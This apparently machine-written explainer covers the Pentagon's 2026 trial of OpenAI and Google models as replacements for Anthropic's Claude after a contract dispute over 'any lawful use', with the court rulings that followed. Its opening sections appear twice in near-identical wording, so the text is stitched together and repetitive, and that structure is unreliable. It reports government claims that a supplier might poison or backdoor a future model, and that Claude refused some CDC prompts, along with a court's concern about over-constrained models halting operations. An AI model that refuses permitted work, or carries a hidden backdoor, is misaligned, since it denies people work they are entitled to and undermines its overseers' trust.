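# The Pentagon's 2026 trial of OpenAI and Google models as replacements for Claude

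## Why the Pentagon set out to replace Claude

In early March 2026 the US Department of Defense began a trial in which 25 heavy AI users compared models from OpenAI, Google and possibly other companies as replacements for Anthropic's Claude. The users worked in five theatre commands, each of which directs US forces in one region of the world. Bloomberg made the trial public on 21 May, relying on one unnamed senior official.

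The Pentagon set out to replace Claude because of a contract dispute with Anthropic, not because the model performed poorly. They disagreed over whether a company that supplies a model may forbid the military some uses that the law allows. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Three days later he announced that the military would stop using it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) (the Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

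### What Claude is and what the military did with it

Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned patterns in language from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Its input, called a prompt, can be a question or a stack of reports with an instruction to summarise them, and it can come from a person or another program. With access to other software, Claude can also work through a task of many steps without a person directing each one. It can make mistakes along the way or act on biases it learned from its training text.

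Much military work takes place on classified networks, closed government computer networks for secret information, where software needs special approval. According to evidence that the government did not rebut before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, after Anthropic hands over a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor for use there, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model also does not change by itself. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one.

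Palantir, a US data-analysis company, built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine intelligence, plan operations and find targets. Claude summarised and sorted intelligence there and had no connection to weapons. Autonomous weapons figure largely in the dispute, but the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes Claude picking out a target and launching a strike by itself only as something the technology could be made to do.

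US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national-security users and supplied through partner companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude gained approval for sensitive unclassified work in the cloud, and in July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

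Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The terms were otherwise looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. As Judge Lin read the record, the Pentagon had not treated the two prohibitions as a security risk before the 2026 dispute.

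### From a contract term to a ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

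On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers. In a memo on AI strategy, he ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, a special arrangement for Anthropic would have been an exception to written policy, and any company hoping to replace Claude faced the same clause.

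Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave a newspaper interview on the subject in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security, which bars the company from military contracts. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later emphasized the conflict between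 these two threats, since it is hard to argue that a supplier is both indispensable and a likely saboteur.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted a directive for the Pentagon to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would serve the Pentagon for at most six more months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

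Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Talks were still going on the next morning, when Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The trial of rival models began during these same days.

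### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic defended its two exceptions partly on technical grounds. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and in the statement of 26 February he called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". On surveillance, he also wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

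For Hegseth, the exceptions amounted to "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In support, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation would then have to wait for the company to answer, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as flexibility.

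Michael's second reason was that he did not trust Anthropic. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, he wrote that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic had grown hostile through the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. The evidence for this was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

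During the litigation, the government stopped arguing that Claude might be shut down in mid-operation. Michael asserted this risk in a declaration of 17 March but left it out of his next one, a week later. The government's lawyers then relied on the narrower danger that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude before delivering it. They also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so their case for singling it out rested on whether Anthropic could be trusted. Since the Pentagon tests new models and decides when to install them, a poisoned update would have to get past its own checks. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that those checks would fail. The lack of evidence weakens the Pentagon's case, but it does not rule out such tampering.

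There is a less dramatic worry that I find easier to credit in the Pentagon's position: a model might simply decline to do something.

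## Why the Pentagon set out to replace Claude

In spring 2026 the US Department of Defense had 25 heavy AI users compare models from OpenAI, Google and possibly other companies as replacements for Anthropic's Claude. The users worked in five theatre commands, each of which directs US forces in one region of the world. The trial began in early March and became public on 21 May, when Bloomberg reported it based on one unnamed senior official's account.

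The Pentagon set out to replace Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic over a contract term, not because Claude performed poorly. They disagreed about whether a supplier may forbid the military some lawful uses of its model. Judge Rita Lin recounted the history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (the Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Three days later, he announced that the military would stop using it.

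### What Claude is and what the military did with it

Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned patterns and associations in language from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. A person or another program gives it a prompt, such as a question or a stack of reports with an instruction to summarise them. With access to other software, such a model can also carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. It can make mistakes or act on biases it absorbed from its training material.

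Much military work takes place on classified networks, closed government computer networks for secret information, where software needs special approval. Once Anthropic hands over a model for these networks to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off, according to evidence that the government did not rebut before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The model does not change by itself either. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one.

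Palantir, a US data-analysis company, built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine intelligence, plan operations and find targets. Claude summarised and sorted intelligence there and had no connection to weapons, although autonomous weapons figure largely in the dispute. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes Claude picking out a target and launching a strike by itself, but this is something someone could build with the technology, not what Claude did in Maven.

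US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national-security users and supplied through partner companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude gained approval for sensitive unclassified work in the cloud, and in July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

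Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The terms were otherwise looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. As Judge Lin read the record, the Pentagon had not treated the two prohibitions as a security risk before the 2026 dispute.

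### From a contract term to a ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Starting in December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

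On 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers, ordering in a memo on AI strategy that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The order came under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, a special arrangement for Anthropic would have been an exception to written policy, and any company hoping to replace Claude faced the same clause.

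Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject in a newspaper interview in February. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security, which bars it from military contracts. He also mentioned the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later held this against him, because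 it is hard to argue that a supplier is both essential and likely to commit sabotage.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then posted an order directing the Pentagon to make the designation. He said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic, he added, would keep serving the Pentagon for at most six months while the Pentagon moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

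Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was still trying to reach a deal on the morning of 4 March, when he wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The trial of rival models began at about the same time.

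### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic defended its two exceptions partly on technical grounds. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and in the statement of 26 February he called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". On surveillance, the company also argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

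Hegseth said the exceptions amounted to "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael supported this by describing a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation would then have to wait for the company to answer, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as flexibility.

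Michael's other reason was that he did not trust Anthropic. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, he wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had grown hostile through the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. The evidence for this complaint was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the use in question, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

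During the California litigation, the government stopped arguing that Claude might be shut down in mid-operation. Michael made that claim in a declaration of 17 March but left it out of his next one, a week later. The government's lawyers then relied on the narrower claim that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude before delivering it. They also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so only doubts about Anthropic's trustworthiness set it apart. The Pentagon tests new models and decides when to install them, so a poisoned update would have to get past its own checks. The government offered no evidence that those checks would fail, which is a real gap in its case, though such tampering remains possible.

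A more mundane worry, that a model might refuse a task, is more credible, and the D.C. Circuit gave it weight. The majority noted that the limits Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In California, government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. That incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, the military's version, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Claude Gov has only some of that model's protections. Claude Gov's monitoring system can score prompts for risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the two contractual prohibitions. The general worry remains, and it would apply to any replacement whose maker trains it to refuse certain requests.

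### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. One is 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the secretary shut a supplier out of sensitive national-security systems. Congress passed it in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service broke into Pentagon classified networks with malware on a USB drive, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. The other is 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on federal purchasing, which lets an agency head bar a supplier of risky information technology from contracts and subcontracts for the agency's work.

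Judge Lin suspended the § 3252 designation on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August. The statute requires a risk that an adversary could sabotage a system, plant harmful functions in it or undermine it in some other way. She read this to mean covert acts, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. She also found procedural faults. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote this one. Judge Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

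By contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case ran, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas stressed the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing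 that the statute did not authorise the action.

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. Judge Lin could not review the § 4713 designation because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review actions under that section, and the § 3252 designation was not before the D.C. Circuit. The statutes also use different wording. § 3252 refers to "an adversary", while § 4713 refers to "any person" and covers the risk that this person may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which is easier to extend to a supplier that builds its own limits into a model.

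In practice, the surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Judge Lin's ruling removed other measures, including Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The government conceded that the order had no basis in statute. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude and said it was free to choose its AI supplier. The Pentagon's search for a replacement was lawful under either court's view.

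The two courts contradict each other on the First Amendment. The majority's argument, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), is about timing. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract, kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when the talks broke down. Judge Lin answered much the same argument by noting that Anthropic's restrictions had caused no alarm for two years, and that talk of a supply-chain risk began only once the dispute was in the press. The majority's account explains well enough why the Pentagon would end the relationship in February, but it is weaker on why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

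Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

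## How the trial was set up and what the users tested

When Anthropic sued on 9 March, a group of military users had already spent about a week trying out its competitors' models. Bloomberg reported this on 21 May, relying on an official who asked for anonymity because the department had not yet made the work public. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the article four days later as *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*. Bloomberg cited no document or second person, so the public has only the account of one official from the department running the project.

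### When the testing began

The official said that testing began at the start of March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the three days are counted from his 27 February post on X, testing began on Monday 2 March. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) both covered the post the day it appeared.

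The likelier date is 2 March, because Bloomberg had already treated the designation as made on 27 February. Hegseth did not sign the formal determination until 3 March, and counting from then would give 6 March. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, reported that Anthropic received its notification on 4 March and that the Pentagon announced the step a day later.

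If that is right, the users started on possible replacements a day before Hegseth signed, and two days before Michael told Amodei that a deal was very close. The Pentagon was preparing to do without Claude while still negotiating to keep it. The talks may still have been sincere, because the Pentagon stood to lose its main model within six months, during a war with Iran, and had good reason to look at alternatives early.

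The trial did not decide which companies could supply the military. OpenAI announced a deal to put ChatGPT on classified military systems before the testing began, within hours of the ban, O'Brien and Toropin reported. On 17 March, about two weeks into the trial, Michael told a defence conference, "We've already deployed OpenAI in the last few weeks", and said Google's Gemini would come next, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. In early May, while testing continued, the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies for classified networks. The users' verdicts could still affect which model the military used for which job, and the official told Bloomberg that particular models might work better in particular situations.

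### The users and the platform

The official called the 25 participants "power users", meaning operators who already make heavy use of the Pentagon's AI tools. The official did not name the five theatre commands or say how many users each supplied.

The 25 power users were not necessarily heavy users of Claude, and some may have had more practice with Gemini before the trial. More than a million people had used GenAI.mil by February, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Gemini was the only frontier model on the platform at that time. Bloomberg did not report what experience the 25 had.

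The users worked on a digital platform separate from Palantir's Maven. The official neither named the platform nor gave a reason for using it. A separate platform let people try unfamiliar models without disrupting the classified operations against Iran for which the military was relying on Maven. But a model could also do well in the trial without anyone having seen how it behaved inside Maven.

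The users tried models from OpenAI and Google on this platform. Bloomberg described these as "among those being examined", so there may have been others. Bloomberg first wrote that the Pentagon wants to see which models its power users most favour, and later in the article that it wants to know which are most effective at supporting military operations. The users' favourite may not be the most effective model, since a user may like a model for its speed or tone when a rival gives more accurate answers. An outsider cannot tell whether the Pentagon was measuring preference or effectiveness without knowing the tasks and the scoring method.

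### What the early tests found

The official described the early results only in general terms. The models responded differently to the same prompt, and users got better results from each when they varied the prompt by model.

Neither result is surprising, because companies train their models on different material and reward different kinds of answers. The same instruction can produce a few bullet points from one model and a long memo from another. A public example comes from the same weeks. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how faculty put four commercial models through the college's oral examination for senior officers: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Each model received the same opening prompt and script. ChatGPT's first answers lasted about 30 seconds, even when the prompt called for at least five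 minutes. Claude spoke to one panel for nine or ten minutes at a time, and the examiners sometimes had to stop it.

Pentagon prompts that work well with Claude may therefore need rewriting for the model that replaces it. People who type their own prompts can do this by trial and error, but if a program sends the prompts automatically, somebody has to find them, rewrite them and check the results.

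On 17 March, Michael made the change sound easier, saying that "the workflows are very similar" and that he expected minimal disruption. Both accounts can be true if staff do the same job in the same order and only have to reword their requests. According to Breaking Defense, he also said that Claude was particularly good at coding and xAI's model at "real-time content", and that Gemini benefited from Google's control of YouTube. He did not attribute these views to the trial, and they sound more like the models' general reputations than test results.

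The official also said that some users had expected to prefer Claude, and that the Pentagon met less resistance to trying other models than it had feared. It had reason to expect some, since Pentagon staff, former officials and IT contractors were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives, according to a Reuters report of 19 March that The Star ran as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

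The official's statement was only about whether users were willing to try other models, not which model they liked best afterwards. Claude was being phased out anyway, so users had reason to cooperate whatever they thought of the decision. The official also gave no figures for how much resistance the Pentagon had expected or met.

### What the official withheld

The official declined to share any metrics or interim rankings, and did not describe the tests or pass on specific feedback about any model. Bloomberg did not report what tasks the users set, whether they worked with classified material, or whether they knew which model was answering. It is also unclear whether Claude was in the comparison. If it was not, the trial could rank the candidates against each other but not against the model they were supposed to replace.

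The official also did not say which versions of the models the users tried. Michael said in a television interview on 21 May that he expected Anthropic's competitors to release models with "similar capabilities" to Anthropic's newest every month or two. At that pace, a ranking from March could be out of date by May.

The closest indication of the tasks comes from the official's general remarks about military AI. The official said it is particularly effective for repetitive work and for making operations more efficient, and that the Pentagon does not want to make wrong decisions in targeting. The official declined to say whether AI had played any role in a strike on a primary school in Iran, citing an ongoing investigation. None of this shows that the 25 users tested the models on targeting.

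The War College exercise was a separate project, but it shows how much more a military institution can disclose. Boyce and colleagues reported that eight faculty members on three panels examined the models in February and March. They used the college's own questions and graded strategic thinking, communication and use of course concepts. Out of a maximum of 4.33, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38 each, and Gemini 3.28.

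The published details also show the study's weaknesses. The examiners knew that they were grading AI systems. The statistical test counted each category grade as a separate result, although each examination produced three, so Claude's lead looks more certain than it is. The models were commercial versions answering by voice, not versions adapted for military networks. The scores are not evidence of what the 25 power users concluded, but they help explain why some of those users expected to prefer Claude. Examination questions are easier to publish than operational work, and the Pentagon may have had good reasons to keep its tasks secret, but it could have published the number of tests or the scoring method without revealing them.

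The official said the Pentagon "may consider" making the final evaluation public. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have done so.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports some impressions that Michael offered in September. He said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and had found Grok "way faster than both of them". He cited no evaluation and gave no figures. His remarks cannot replace the trial's missing results, because they describe people using newer versions of the models inside Maven, months after the trial.

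### What later accounts added

Other websites soon retold the story with unsourced details that Bloomberg had not reported. The most common addition is xAI's Grok. The day after Bloomberg's article came out, *Department of Defense Evaluates New AI Systems Following Anthropic's Blacklisting* (Miller, 2026) listed it among the models under test. So did PixelMind AI's *Inside GenAI.mil* and Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Tech Times cited Bloomberg for the trial and called the testing of xAI's models "well-sourced".

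The anonymous official named only OpenAI and Google. xAI's Grok may well have been in the trial too, though the evidence doesn't confirm it. Bloomberg's wording doesn't rule it out, and in March Michael spoke of xAI as one of the alternatives to Anthropic. In February, a source told Axios that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of its models at any level of classification (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

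The evidence is better against another addition, that the users worked on GenAI.mil. Miller and PixelMind AI both named the portal as the trial's platform, and PixelMind AI added that the Pentagon had created it to evaluate frontier models. But the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 for everyday use by its staff, with Gemini as the only model (Nextgov, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). In mid-June OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to arrive there the following month (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok did not join the portal until 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). An ordinary user of GenAI.mil therefore could not have compared OpenAI's model with Google's there in March or May.

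The portal's purpose also doesn't fit the trial well. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models for combat, while the trial was about support for military operations. PixelMind AI's version also contradicts itself, because it says the users ran "classified workloads" on a portal that handles only unclassified work.

This does not completely rule out GenAI.mil. Work on a military version of ChatGPT for the portal began in February, and the 25 users could have had early access to it, though nobody has reported that they did. The Pentagon also had other places to run such a test. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) described giving the military's combatant commands access to many of the latest models through a workspace run by the Army. It also mentioned Advana, a Pentagon data platform with built-in AI models.

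The mix-up may have started with the Pentagon's February announcement that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil. Someone who read it quickly could have assumed that ChatGPT was already on the platform when the trial began.

Miller and PixelMind AI both dated the trial's start to 1 March, a Sunday only two days after Hegseth's declaration. PixelMind AI described the users as "analysts, mission planners and operators", and JBizNews' *Pentagon Tests Rival AI Models In Race To Replace Anthropic* said some of them came from "intelligence operations". Bloomberg called them operators and did not give their jobs.

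TaxHeal's *Pentagon Tests OpenAI and Google Models to Replace Anthropic’s Claude* (2026) stayed closer to the original. It kept the five commands and named only OpenAI and Google as the companies under test, but it added "battlefield and logistical scenarios" as the tasks. It also reported that users gave every model identical prompts, but omitted the official's further comment that changing the prompts for each model had helped.

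JBizNews also told readers to expect the group's recommendations "in the coming weeks", and wrote that the "company ultimately selected" would take over a major contract. The official had given Bloomberg no deadline, and had said that the Pentagon wanted its operators to have several models, with no company favoured.

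## Which models were available and on what terms

When the trial began in early March, OpenAI had an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google did not reach one until late April, about three weeks before Bloomberg reported the trial. Both companies accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused. Both say their models are not for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, though critics doubt that the contracts bind the military to these limits.

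### What a model needs on a classified network

Before soldiers can use a model on a classified network, its maker needs a contract for that work with the Pentagon or one of its existing suppliers. The Pentagon then has to approve the system for secret data. It grades cloud services by "impact level". Level 5 is for sensitive unclassified information, the kind people handle on GenAI.mil, and Level 6 is for classified data, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Gemini's availability on GenAI.mil therefore did not clear it for use on classified networks.

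A cloud provider with approved facilities also has to host the model, because large models need data centres full of specialised chips and people on a closed network cannot send prompts to a company's ordinary website. Finally, users need a way to reach the model. A chat window is enough for someone who types questions, but for a model to do Claude's job in Maven, engineers have to connect it to the software so that Maven can send it prompts and use the answers.

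### Four contracts, one model on classified networks

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, the most the Pentagon could spend rather than a promised payment. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task of several steps. The Pentagon did not specify the missions at the time (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

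The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) added more detail in September 2026, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They would give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief it on how the models performed, and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and sets of test questions based on the Pentagon's uses of AI.

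The awards were "other transactions", agreements outside the standard federal purchasing rules. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the terms of such an agreement are whatever the two sides negotiate. The Pentagon can negotiate broad rights and a company can negotiate restrictions, so four awards of the same size could have quite different limits.

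None of the four awards was enough to put a model on a classified network. Claude reached one separately, through Palantir, and Anthropic had already gone through its long security vetting. The other three companies' agreements for GenAI.mil covered unclassified work. In February 2026 Jeans and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had dropped many of its usual user restrictions for the portal, and that Google and xAI had made similar deals. OpenAI said it would need a new or modified agreement to go beyond unclassified work.

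OpenAI later said it had stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. A Pentagon official gave Axios a different reason in mid-February, saying that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Both explanations may be true. On 19 February, Axios still described Claude as the only model available in the military's classified systems. xAI was the first to follow and reached an agreement for classified use of Grok on 23 February, according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*.

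### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post against Anthropic. They had negotiated it in a few days, and Altman later called it "definitely rushed". Neither side has published the full text. On 28 February, OpenAI released extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

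The contract language in the extracts is looser than the red lines. It allows the military to use the models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not direct autonomous weapons by themselves where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control", but the clause forbids nothing where no such rule exists. The original text also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but this limit too was defined by existing law. The models could not be used for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws allow it.

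In the backlash that followed, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of ChatGPT helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. On 2 March, probably the same day the 25 users began their tests, OpenAI announced additions to the contract. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans inside the United States, and deliberate tracking with purchased personal data counts as surveillance. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the models without a new agreement.

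The difference between OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's centred on purchased data. US authorities may lawfully buy information about Americans from data brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that if authorities let AI analyse enough of this data, they "may end up, in effect, engaging in mass surveillance". In 2021 The New York Times reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought data on Americans' movements without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

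Unlike OpenAI's first version, Anthropic's exception would have barred mass surveillance of Americans even where the law allowed it. The additions of 2 March considerably reduced this difference, at least in the written terms.

Anthropic wanted to exclude lethal autonomous weapons whatever the law said, whereas OpenAI's clause depends on rules such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which had anonymous contributors, points out that the directive does not define "appropriate" and that the government has called it a flexible term.

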